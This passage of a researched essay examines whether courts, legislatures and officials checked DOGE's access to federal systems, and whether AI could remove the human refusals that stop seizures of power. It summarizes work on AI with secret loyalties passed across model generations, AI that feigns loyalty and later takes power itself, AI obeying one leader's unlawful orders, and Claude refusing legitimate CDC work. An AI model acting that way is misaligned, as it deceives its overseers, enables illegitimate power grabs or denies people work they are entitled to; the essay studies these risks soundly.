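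The courts moved fastest in the Treasury case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *State of New York v. Trump*, 19 states sued on February 7, 2025, and Judge Paul Engelmayer ruled the next day. He allowed only career staff who needed the Treasury's systems for their jobs to use them, and told everyone else to destroy any copies of the data they had made. On February 21, Judge Jeannette Vargas issued a longer-lasting injunction. She allowed one DOGE employee access on April 11, after the Treasury had trained and vetted him, and extended the same terms to others on May 27.

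The injunction therefore changed how DOGE got access and delayed it by about three and a half months, but didn't keep DOGE out permanently. Musk left the government the same week. The delay was substantial for an organization whose leader had only a few months. The State of New York's *Brief for state appellees* (2026) shows that the states were still defending the injunction more than a year after winning it.

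Supporters of the administration objected to this delay. *Three Months Later, DOGE Finally Gets Access To Treasury Payment Systems*, a post on the conservative legal blog Legal Insurrection, complained that the president could never get those months back. The complaint has some force, because Engelmayer's first order excluded all political appointees, and the court had to amend it three days later to let Senate-confirmed Treasury officials back in. A judge who acts within a day, after hearing mainly from one side, can block lawful government action as well as an abuse of power.

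In the OPM case, by contrast, the final ruling came 21 months after DOGE's access began. By then, many DOGE staff had left and OPM had withdrawn their access, as Trujillo (2026) acknowledges in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which supported the plaintiffs. Judge Denise Cote found that the government had not credibly explained why DOGE needed personal data to modernize the agency, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026).

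Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs still want DOGE staff to delete any copies of the data they hold. A court can order that, but compliance is difficult to check because someone may have moved a copy elsewhere. Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says* reports that the judge in the Maryland Social Security case is letting the plaintiffs seek evidence on whether DOGE flouted her orders.

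Delay hurt the plaintiffs in a different way in the foreign aid case. The administration closed the US Agency for International Development as an independent agency on July 1, 2025. On September 26 the Supreme Court let it keep withholding $4 billion while the litigation continued. The legal authority to spend most of that money was due to expire four days later, so the administration could avoid spending it without winning the case, by withholding it until then.

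A court can prevent harm only if someone discovers the act, persuades a judge and gets the order obeyed before the damage is done. Copying a database may take hours, so even Engelmayer's one-day response could have come too late to prevent it. Closing an agency takes weeks or months, which gives a court more time to act. An aid programme can restart after a short freeze, but restarting is harder once its staff have found other jobs and its clinics have shut. A court might therefore be an effective check on some uses of a node but nearly useless against others.

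Slow or incomplete compliance with court orders added to the delay. Roll Call reported that members of the administration publicly contemplated resisting court orders within three weeks of taking office. By July 2025, more than 160 lawsuits against the administration had produced a substantive ruling, and it had been accused of flouting the courts in a third of them, according to a count that Carrier and Carothers quote. They describe open disobedience, narrow readings of orders and delays in carrying them out. An accusation does not prove defiance, and the count includes minor disputes as well as serious ones. But for a plaintiff whose funding runs out in a month, slow compliance may be almost as bad as refusal.

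### The Supreme Court's limits on nationwide injunctions

A *universal*, or nationwide, injunction stops the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who have not sued. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. CASA* that federal judges probably lack the power to issue such injunctions. The case arose from Trump's attempt to deny citizenship to some children born in the United States. In general, a judge can now fully protect only the people, groups or states that sue. If 20 states sue over a policy, the government may be able to continue it in the other 30.

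After the ruling, plaintiffs can still bring a class action on behalf of everyone affected, and a judge in New Hampshire used one to block the citizenship order again within two weeks. Class actions are harder to bring, though, because a judge must first agree that the members have enough in common. The Court also left open whether the Administrative Procedure Act lets judges set aside an agency's decision for everyone.

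The limits probably matter less for access to a central system than for policies that officials apply person by person. It is hard to keep DOGE out of one plaintiff's record in a payment database while letting it read the rest. The Supreme Court allows relief that happens to help people who haven't sued if the plaintiffs need it for their own protection. Dismissals and grant cancellations are easier to reverse one at a time, so the government can restore the job or grant of someone who sues without restoring anyone else's.

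The Supreme Court's emergency orders affected the systems discussed here more directly. The Court let DOGE read Social Security records before any court had made a final ruling on whether the access was lawful, and something similar happened with a database that election officials can use to check voters' citizenship.

Congress created that system, known as SAVE, in 1986, and the Department of Homeland Security upgraded it in 2025. A district judge ruled against the upgrade. On September 4, 2026, the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one against suspending her ruling in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). The majority noted that the government had raised its central arguments only after losing in the lower court. But the Supreme Court let the government reinstate the database before the November elections, according to Law360's *Supreme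 Court Revives DHS Voter Citizenship Database*.

In cases like these, the interim decision can determine most of the practical outcome. A final ruling in 2027 could stop future use of the database, but it couldn't undo officials' use of it in the 2026 elections.

### Speed and severity compared with other countries

Carrier and Carothers, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compared Trump's first seven months with democratic backsliding in Brazil, Ecuador, El Salvador, Hungary, India, Poland and Turkey. They found that he moved faster than the leaders of those countries but had done less lasting damage than most of them.

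Hungary and Poland came closest to matching the speed of Trump's administration. In their first year, both governments took on the courts, the media and the civil service. But Hungary took about a year to gain the control over government staff that Trump sought in his early days, and Poland's government took months to begin openly rejecting court rulings, which Trump's did within weeks. Most other leaders worked on one institution at a time, while Trump's administration pressed the executive branch, the other branches and civil society all at once, which made it harder for opponents to keep up.

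On severity, Carrier and Carothers point out that Trump had not rewritten the constitution, restructured the courts or changed the rules of Congress. Unlike Turkey's president, he also had not imprisoned major opposition figures. His party held only narrow majorities, Senate rules let a minority block most bills, and the US Constitution is unusually hard to amend. He therefore relied on executive orders, emergency powers, dismissals and control of federal money.

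If they are right, one effect of the legal vetoes was to divert the president's efforts toward the executive branch, where he needed the fewest approvals. This also made his changes easier to reverse. Another president can repeal an executive order in a day, while Poland's new government has struggled to repair institutions that its predecessor changed by law.

The comparison of severity is somewhat unfair, however, because it sets seven months in the United States against a decade or more in Hungary and Turkey. A fairer comparison would look at each country seven months after its leader took office, and by then Hungary had weakened its Constitutional Court. Carrier and Carothers also chose well-known cases and judged them without a formal scale, so "faster than most" describes these eight countries and may not hold for others. The steep fall that V-Dem recorded in US legislative constraints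 in 2025 supports their view of the speed, but it also suggests the damage that year went beyond a change in tone.

### Did the checks hold?

On the optimistic reading, the veto points worked. States got an order protecting the Treasury's systems within a day of suing. Judges repeatedly ruled against the administration, and it often complied. When Trump ordered new proof-of-citizenship rules for voters in March 2025, a judge blocked the main one a month later. Most importantly, the 2026 midterm elections took place, and the president's party lost both houses of Congress. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Democrats won by wide margins and will take control in January 2027.

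The election is strong evidence that control of federal systems did not give the president control over who wins. State and local officials run American elections, so a federal database can affect the voter rolls only if they act on it. This fits Luttwak's third condition, since the president held the centre of the federal government but not the 50 other centres in the states. The result is much weaker evidence of what voters thought of DOGE, because a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections.

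On the pessimistic reading, the checks worked too late. The new Congress will meet nearly two years after the foreign aid freeze began. It can hold hearings, demand documents and refuse to fund what it dislikes. But Trump can veto any bill to rebuild an agency, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. Gains in power are hard to reverse, as in the simple veto-player model. Experienced staff may not return even if Congress offers them their old jobs.

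Both readings are partly right because they refer to different kinds of power. Control of central systems let the administration gather information and stop activities quickly, and some of those effects will last. It did not give the administration control of state governments, judges or voters. Anyone trying to rule indefinitely would also need to control them or make them irrelevant.

It is also unclear how far DOGE's access got round Congress. The Republican majorities mostly went along with the president, and in July 2025 they voted to cancel about $9 billion of spending, most of it foreign aid. A Congress that wanted to protect its spending decisions could have held up Trump's nominees or the laws he wanted. The episode shows that a president can act through central systems when the legislature is friendly. It doesn't show whether he could do so against a hostile one, a harder test that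 begins in January 2027.

### What AI contributed

Very little of this required AI. The four disputes in the table were about passwords, permissions and withheld money. A president in 1995 could have frozen foreign aid or given loyal staff access to personnel records.

DOGE did use AI for some tasks. In June 2025 the news organization ProPublica reported that a DOGE engineer had used an AI model to flag more than 2,000 Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for possible cancellation. The tool read only the opening part of each contract and sometimes badly overstated the contract's value. The department said that its staff reviewed the suggestions, and by the time of the report it had cancelled only a small fraction of the flagged contracts. People with ordinary legal authority carried out the cancellations that the AI had helped select.

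AI models have improved a lot since then, and they could make access to the same systems much more useful. If 20 people each read one file a minute, eight hours a day for 250 days a year, they would need more than eight years to read the files of 20 million employees, retirees and applicants. A database search can already sort people by job or age in seconds, so AI would add little there. It would help with emails, performance reviews and other free text, where someone looking for disloyal officials now needs many readers. AI could do that reading in days, with far fewer people involved who might object or tell a journalist.

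## Can AI replace the officials and soldiers whose refusal stops a seizure?

Leaders need other people for more than reading files. Someone also has to draft the decrees, run the ministries and, in a coup or self-coup, occupy the parliament building. Soldiers and officials in Guatemala, Brazil and South Korea had practical vetoes because the plotters could not do those jobs without them.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could do enough of the work of officials and soldiers for a very small group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. They use "coup" for seizures by presidents and company executives as well as by military officers.

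### The argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Every ruler so far has needed many people. Armies need soldiers, governments need officials and economies need workers, so even a dictator depends on a good deal of cooperation.
2. AI could come to do this work better and more cheaply than people, including physical work done through robots.
3. Competition will push armed forces and governments to use it. They need not automate everything, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup.
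4. The AI might be loyal to one leader, secretly loyal to someone else, or available only to a few people.
5. Someone in the right position could therefore seize power with few human supporters or none.

The history of coups supports the claim that rulers need many people to cooperate, but those people often do. Peru's army obeyed Fujimori and Tunisia's obeyed Saied, so robot soldiers would have changed little in either country. Forethought is more worried about mature democracies, where coup attempts are rare because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If that is right, replacing soldiers with AI would mostly remove a deterrent. Coups that are deterred are never attempted and leave hardly any trace in the record, so the few known refusals may understate how much protection a democracy would lose.

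The claim about AI's abilities is a forecast. Davidson and his co-authors were describing systems better than top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and far beyond anything available in early 2025. They estimate that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies.

A leader might stage a coup with AI even if no one had learned to control such systems reliably. The AI might only pretend to be loyal, and the coup could succeed until the AI took power for itself.

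### Three ways AI could weaken a veto

*Singular loyalty* means that an AI workforce obeys one leader or a small group. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival country leads an army to quickly replace soldiers with robots. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, asks that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but don't specify which takes priority when they conflict, so the robots would carry out an illegal order in some situations.

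This is plausible because the request sounds reasonable and a better instruction is hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the supreme court may each claim that the law is on their side. Forethought points out that a committee that interprets the law could stage a coup if powerful AI systems always deferred to it.

If AI systems loyal to one person replace officials and soldiers, practical vetoes disappear because nobody is left to refuse, stall or leak. Legal vetoes still exist but lose much of their force. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a 2026 research agenda by three legal scholars, explains that human officials respond to the law because it protects them from dismissal if they refuse an illegal order, and because a later president may prosecute them if they obey one. An AI system has no job or freedom to lose, so a court ruling affects its conduct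 only if its developers designed it to respond to such rulings.

An AI system with a *secret loyalty* appears to serve the institution that uses it but actually serves someone else, most likely an executive at a leading AI company. If AI does most of the research at that company, the executive could tell it to build the loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation could pass the loyalty on, eventually to systems that control weapons. An army would test the systems it bought, but its testers might have weaker AI than the developer. Forethought judged that secretly building such a loyalty into a prominent model would still have been very difficult in 2025.

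A secret loyalty built into an AI system defeats a legal veto by deceiving the people who hold it. A defence committee could study a contract for the system, demand changes and approve it without discovering the loyalty. Officers who refused to join a coup might then be unable to control their own weapons.

With *exclusive access*, only a few people can use the most capable AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI speeds up its own development, those internal models could become far more capable than the public ones within a few months. Exclusive access mainly threatens legal vetoes, because it could help a leader win elections, divide opponents and find gaps in the constitution while judges and legislators work with inferior tools. Fewer employees would also know what the best systems can do, so fewer could warn others.

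### The military route

Forethought describes four ways one person might gain control of automated forces. The command structure might give that person too much authority, the systems might be secretly loyal to that person, or someone with superior AI might hack them. A company or official might also build a force in secret, even if the army had automated nothing.

The opportunities to stop a seizure change as it goes on:

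| Stage | Legal vetoes | Practical vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up weapons research | Legislature can refuse money or set conditions | Researchers can refuse or raise the alarm |
| The army deploys systems that replace soldiers | Legislature or courts can restrict their use | Officers can refuse to rely on them |
| One person gains control of enough systems | The law can require several people to approve orders | Engineers, testers and officers can object if they notice |
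| That person orders the seizure | Parliament or a court can declare it illegal | The remaining human forces can resist |
| The new ruler automates other work | None that the ruler has to respect | Strikes lose force as AI does the strikers' jobs |

South Korea's National Assembly voted to lift martial law after the troops had moved, and the vote still mattered because soldiers could respond to it. A legislature facing an automated force would have to act years earlier, before the force was deployed.

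Automation could make some coups harder. A general who wanted to overthrow an elected president would get no help from robots that obeyed only the president. But like a presidential guard, such robots would offer no protection against a president who tried to seize power.

### The backsliding route

The other route does not need robots. In Forethought's version, it has roughly these stages:

1. A head of state moves the most advanced AI development into a new agency, citing national security, and keeps the best systems to himself.
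2. His party uses them to plan campaigns and tailor messages, and wins elections by landslides.
3. The government watches more people and enforces the law selectively against opponents. Loyal AI replaces officials, perhaps including those who run elections.
4. The leader uses an emergency, possibly one he has engineered, to claim further powers.
5. He dissolves the legislature once too few people are able to object.

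Apart from the AI, much of this resembles what elected leaders have already done. Hungary's ruling party needed only one big election win to get control of the constitution. Most of the attacks on democracy that Friesen and Riedl recorded succeeded, so AI would assist a method that already works well. Replacing officials and soldiers would also remove the possibility that they refuse, which was rare but effective in Friesen and Riedl's data.

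The election landslides are the most doubtful step. Forethought itself says it is unclear how much better AI would be than people at campaigning and strategy. If the opposition has similar AI, much of the advantage disappears.

### Why the number of helpers matters

A plot that needs fewer helpers has fewer chances to fail through defection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each helper independently has a 2 percent chance of refusing or exposing the plan, and that a single defection ruins it. The plan then has about a 13 percent chance of surviving if it needs 100 helpers (0.98^100), compared with about 90 percent if it needs five (0.98^5).

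Real helpers are not independent, since they read the same news and may all trust or distrust the same leader. Suppose that half the time each has only a 0.1 percent chance of defecting, and the rest of the time each has a 3.9 percent chance. The average is still 2 percent, but the large plot now does much better:

| Helpers needed | All comply, if independent | All comply, if they share a mood |
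|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 46% |
| 20 | 67% | 72% |
| 5 | 90% | 91% |

So AI gives a plotter less of an advantage when potential helpers tend to think alike.

The assumption that one defection is fatal fits exposure better than refusal. One officer who tells a journalist can wreck a secret plan, but a general with 100 officers can usually proceed if two refuse. If each officer has the original 2 percent chance of refusing, and the plan fails only when at least ten refuse, it will survive more than 99.9 percent of the time. Reducing the number of helpers is therefore most useful while a plot has to stay secret.

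Once a seizure is public, its success depends more on whether people expect others to obey. An army can therefore lose its practical veto well before it has automated every unit. In the earlier example, each of ten colonels obeys only if he expects at least six others to obey. If AI that always obeys takes over six of their units, each of the four remaining colonels knows that six others will obey, so all four obey too. If AI ran only five units, the five remaining colonels could still defeat the order by refusing together.

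### AI as a tool of presidential control

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Alan Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, reaches a similar worry from American constitutional law, without assuming superhuman AI. He discusses the *unitary executive* theory, which holds that the US Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who exercises it. The theory has gained support at the Supreme Court. But no president can supervise nearly three million employees, and officials may delay an instruction, interpret it narrowly or not know what the president wants. Rozenshtein thinks these practical limits have restrained presidents more than constitutional limits have.

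He expects AI to remove them by acting as the president's "cognitive proxy". Developers would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and agencies would use it to check whether their memos and recommendations matched his preferences. The model could predict his view on questions he had never considered, such as a wetlands permit or the labelling of organic food, and staff could check a sample of its answers with him. An official who wanted to stall would find it harder to claim not to understand what the president wanted, and the same software could search messages for signs of dissent.

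Rozenshtein also describes four ways AI could expand a president's power: more frequent emergencies, near-total enforcement of the law, mass propaganda, and secret military systems too fast and opaque to oversee. Near-total enforcement could expand that power without any veto player agreeing to it. Congress wrote many harsh penalties assuming that officials would overlook minor offences. If AI found every visa overstay and small regulatory breach, the same laws would become far more severe. This is *policy drift*, in which a rule's effect changes because the world changes and nobody updates the rule. A president who liked the result could veto any bill to soften the laws.

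Some of his evidence is thin. He cites DOGE's use of Meta's AI model Llama 2 to classify employees' replies to the government's resignation offer in early 2025, but sorting emails is a much smaller task than steering every decision in 400 agencies. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, which he co-wrote, acknowledges that AI has not yet transformed how the executive branch works.

Greater control over officials is also not a seizure of power in itself. An elected president is entitled to have lawful policies carried out, and officials who stall can frustrate voters as well as autocrats. The danger is that AI works equally well for carrying out unlawful orders. The Lawfare agenda, whose three authors disagree about how large a role AI should have in government, adds that scandals such as the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib became public because employees spoke up, which AI systems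 will not do by default.

### How likely is it?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a piece for Forethought's newsletter, a writer posting as nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. If there is an even chance that both assumptions hold, this scenario adds about 12 percentage points to the overall chance of such control.

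Most of the risk involves presidents, prime ministers or dictators. The two most likely routes are that an autocracy gets ahead of the democracies in AI, or that a democratic leader allies with a leading AI company. nonplus assigns about 8 percent in total to the routes that involve only a company's leader.

The author describes these numbers as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model that itself runs on more detailed gut estimates. They are useful for seeing which routes one informed person takes most seriously, but they are not measured rates. The 23 percent is also not an estimate of how often constitutional checks would fail, because a few people could end up in control without getting past any veto player in a democracy if an autocracy wins the race to superintelligence.

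### How much of this work has AI taken over?

By late 2026 the US government used AI widely, though mostly to assist its staff. Its inventory listed 3,611 uses across the executive branch as of April 13, about half of them deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. This total is a poor measure of how many people the government could do without, because it counts a tool that summarizes documents the same as one that decides benefit claims.

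AI already saves a lot of labour in some narrow tasks. Rozenshtein reports that 20 people using Project Maven, a Pentagon system for analysing video, can do what once took 2,000. This doesn't show that AI has removed 1,980 potential vetoes, because plotters wouldn't ask most video analysts to join a coup. If AI did cut the number of helpers a plot needed from 2,000 to 20, the plot would go from almost never surviving to surviving two-thirds of the time, according to the calculation above.

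The US military is starting to use AI for more sensitive work. US forces reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help with targeting in Iran (Forethought, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, 2026). *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a system of software agents that would suggest targets to commanders. According to documents obtained for *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), the military is also trying to deploy autonomous agents that can hack its adversaries.

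A less publicized project may matter as much for oversight. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the Pentagon is testing AI to manage how it classifies sensitive information. Classification affects what journalists and the public can learn about the armed forces, and the officials who do this work can sometimes notice when secrecy hides wrongdoing.

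None of these programmes replaces the soldiers who would have to hold a parliament building. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to develop robotic and autonomous capabilities across the armed forces. The command is due to start late in 2027, according to *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026). Two months after the proposal, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the preparations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

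In 2025 Rozenshtein expected AI to build large software projects and produce advanced mathematical proofs by 2030 at the latest, and it was already doing both by late 2026. Robots that could do everything an infantry soldier does would need much more technical progress. Officials' practical veto therefore seems likely to weaken before soldiers' does, which makes the backsliding route the more immediate danger. However, governments adopt software slowly, so officials can keep their jobs for years after AI becomes able to do them.

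### Can legislatures refuse to buy it?

Armed forces and ministries have to pay for most of the systems they use, so a legislature that controls the budget may be able to stop a dangerous system before it is built. A legal veto is strongest then, because people still do the work of the state and can obey the veto.

Congress's power to stop the executive branch from replacing people with AI depends largely on whether it can do so by doing nothing. If the Pentagon needs new money for a fleet of robots, Congress can block the fleet by not approving the money. If an agency can buy software from its existing budget, Congress has to pass a law to stop it. The president can veto that law, and Rozenshtein finds it hard to imagine the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

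Forethought's policy paper suggests getting round this by attaching new rules to the bills that Congress has to pass every year for the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Members find this easier than passing a separate law, and a president who vetoed the rules would lose the rest of the bill too. Congress has time to set conditions in at least one annual defence bill before the Autonomous Warfare Command's planned start.

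Existing rules put few limits on replacing soldiers with AI. The only rule specific to autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive, which the department could rescind at any time. No rules specifically cover general-purpose AI in the armed forces, though such systems might one day direct whole battalions.

Forethought's earlier report proposes conditions to prevent coups. The armed forces would buy from several suppliers that use AI from different developers, so that secret loyalties in one developer's AI could not affect most of the weapons. No single person would control enough autonomous systems to seize power. Junior officers could each command a few, as they now command soldiers, or the use of large groups of systems could require approval from several senior officials. A court might also have the power to block an unlawful order.

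Courts have always depended on other people to enforce their rulings, but if weapons could not carry out an order that a court had blocked, the court's veto would work without that help. This restriction would be hard to accept in a war, when a delay of minutes could get people killed. A narrower rule, covering only the use of force inside the country, would reduce that risk.

Software is harder to control through the budget than weapons are. A model that an agency buys to draft memos can also read its employees' messages, and an update can change how the model treats orders without a new contract. Some capable models are free to download. DOGE could use Llama 2 without Meta's agreement, as Rozenshtein notes, so Meta had no sale to refuse. The Lawfare agenda leaves open whether Congress should approve individual AI systems for particular functions, how it could be confident that a system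 had no hidden behaviour, and how far it may constitutionally go in attaching conditions to purchases.

Classification may also keep legislators from learning how an agency uses an AI system it has bought. They would have to act before anyone had abused the system, while the danger still looked theoretical and military rivals were building their own. South Korea's legislators could see the danger because soldiers were already in their building.

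### Must a leader still win over the people who run the AI?

For now, AI systems depend on people who train them, run the data centres, set the permissions and repair the hardware. These people may gain the practical veto that soldiers lose. The Russian railway workers who stopped General Kornilov in 1917 were in a similar position. Forethought notes that researchers at AI companies have a lot of bargaining power with their employers, as their salaries show, and suggests that these researchers organize around limits on government use of AI.

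There would be far fewer engineers than soldiers, though, and a leader could choose them for their loyalty. In the helper calculation, five engineers would be as big an obstacle as the original 100 helpers only if each had about a 33 percent chance of refusing or exposing the plan. Some engineers might well be that independent, but a careful plotter would avoid hiring them.

Many people might also help a seizure without knowing it. An engineer who makes a weapons system obey the commander-in-chief is following an ordinary instruction from a lawful authority. The leader may not decide to misuse the system until years later, perhaps after losing an election, and by then the engineer has no order to refuse. This makes it much harder to rely on technical staff to take the place of reluctant soldiers. Auditors and legislators can still examine the system's chain of command in advance, unless the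 design is secret.

AI may eventually replace the technical staff too. Forethought expects that once AI can do AI research, a few executives could direct the work that large teams do now. If that happens before governments settle who may give orders to military systems, there may be hardly anyone left inside the project to object.

A leader would still have to trust the machines. Officers can sound out colleagues before a coup, but nobody can be sure how thousands of autonomous systems will respond to an order they have never received. If the systems refused, or turned out to be loyal to someone else, the leader could go to prison for life. Forethought suggests that he could ask an AI adviser whether the systems would support him. But the adviser might itself be secretly loyal to someone else.

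## Can AI systems and their makers act as checks themselves?

A leader who can't be sure that his AI systems will obey him has some reason to hesitate. Developers could strengthen that reason by training AI to refuse unlawful orders. They could also refuse to supply AI for certain uses. Another proposal is to give legislatures, courts and auditors AI as capable as the executive's.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

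Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argued for such refusals in *Law-Following AI* (2025), in the Fordham Law Review. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarizes their proposal, AI agents would have a general duty to obey the law. Developers would design them to refuse to act illegally even when breaking the law would benefit the people the agents work for.

The idea comes from the law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf. A human agent who breaks the law is answerable for it even when following an employer's orders, and so has a reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about "AI henchmen" that would have no such reason. They propose giving AI agents legal duties without legal rights.

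This would restore a practical veto at the moment a leader gives the order, if the system can tell that the order is unlawful. That was hard to tell in Seoul on the night of December 3, 2024. The president had issued a decree, and neither the National Assembly nor a court had yet ruled against it when the troops set out. Some soldiers stalled anyway. A developer could similarly make a system wait whenever the legality of using force domestically is in dispute. A short wait would have been enough in Seoul, but the same rule could stop a government from defending a parliament against a mob if the mob's leaders disputed the order.

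The law may also permit much of what a seizure of power requires. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at AI's speed and scale, and that many laws depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. An official who reads one citizen's public posts does little damage, but an AI system that reads everyone's could find most of a government's opponents. Hungary's and Poland's ruling parties weakened the courts largely through legislation, which an AI that strictly followed the law would have helped draft.

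### Claude's constitution

Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to do more than obey the law. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company tries to train into the model. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks.

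Anthropic's constitution for Claude flatly forbids it to assist flagrant attempts to seize extreme and illegitimate control. In less obvious cases, Claude has to judge legitimacy, partly by whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether that power remains subject to courts, elections and other checks, and whether the person is acting openly. Anthropic doesn't want Claude's support for checks and balances to depend on whether current law requires them, because existing laws may not anticipate powerful AI.

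These tests can conflict. Hungary's ruling party won an election in 2010 and changed the law through public votes in parliament, so it would do fairly well on the tests of process and openness. But the changes made the government much less accountable. Suppose a ministry had asked Claude to draft the law that lowered judges' retirement age. Agreeing would help capture the courts, but refusing would mean that a private company's product was obstructing an elected government's bill because of a contested political judgement. Human officials face the same dilemma, but they don't all get their idea of legitimacy from one employer.

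Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown. This is reasonable, since an AI that fought off correction might be a step toward an AI takeover. But it also lets Anthropic train the refusals away, so they restrain its customers more than Anthropic itself. A company executive who could install a secret loyalty could presumably also remove a refusal. The constitution covers only Claude models for general use, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialized models don't fully fit it.

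There is little public evidence on whether current models would refuse to help with a realistic power grab. A model can easily refuse to help with a coup that is described openly. A harder test would split the plan into ordinary-looking tasks, such as drafting an emergency decree, sorting officials by political sympathy and planning guard rotas, and give each to a separate copy of the model.

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's work. That was a sensible response, since everyone regarded the refusals as a mistake. But a government that wanted to get rid of a justified refusal could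 present it as the same kind of fault.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The court's order also gives the fullest account of what happened when an AI company refused to remove limits on military use. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms of use prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

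In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address. If he was right about the law, an AI that only followed the law could have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

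The dispute came to a head in early 2026:

- **February 24.** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.
- **February 26.** Amodei refused. He said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that some uses could undermine democratic values or were beyond what AI could safely do.
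- **February 27.** President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.
- **March 3.** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The next day the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

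Michael's more specific complaint was that Anthropic had told the department it would need to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction. He considered this an approval role in military operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage restrictions.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws:

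| | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A procurement law for sensitive military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early decision | Suspended the government's measures on March 26 | Refused to suspend the designation on April 8 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, August 27 | For the government, 2–1, September 25 |
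| Central reason | The government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and exceeded its powers under the procurement law. She relied partly on evidence that once the department had a model, Anthropic could not change it, shut it down or see the department's prompts. She also stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

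Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit wrote that the department had good reason to worry that Anthropic would build Claude to refuse military work that the department thought its contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

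The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which weakened its reason for singling out Anthropic. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing, Judge Neomi Rao also called the technology a black box, but she and Katsas suggested that its unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier could justify the designation (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

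Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

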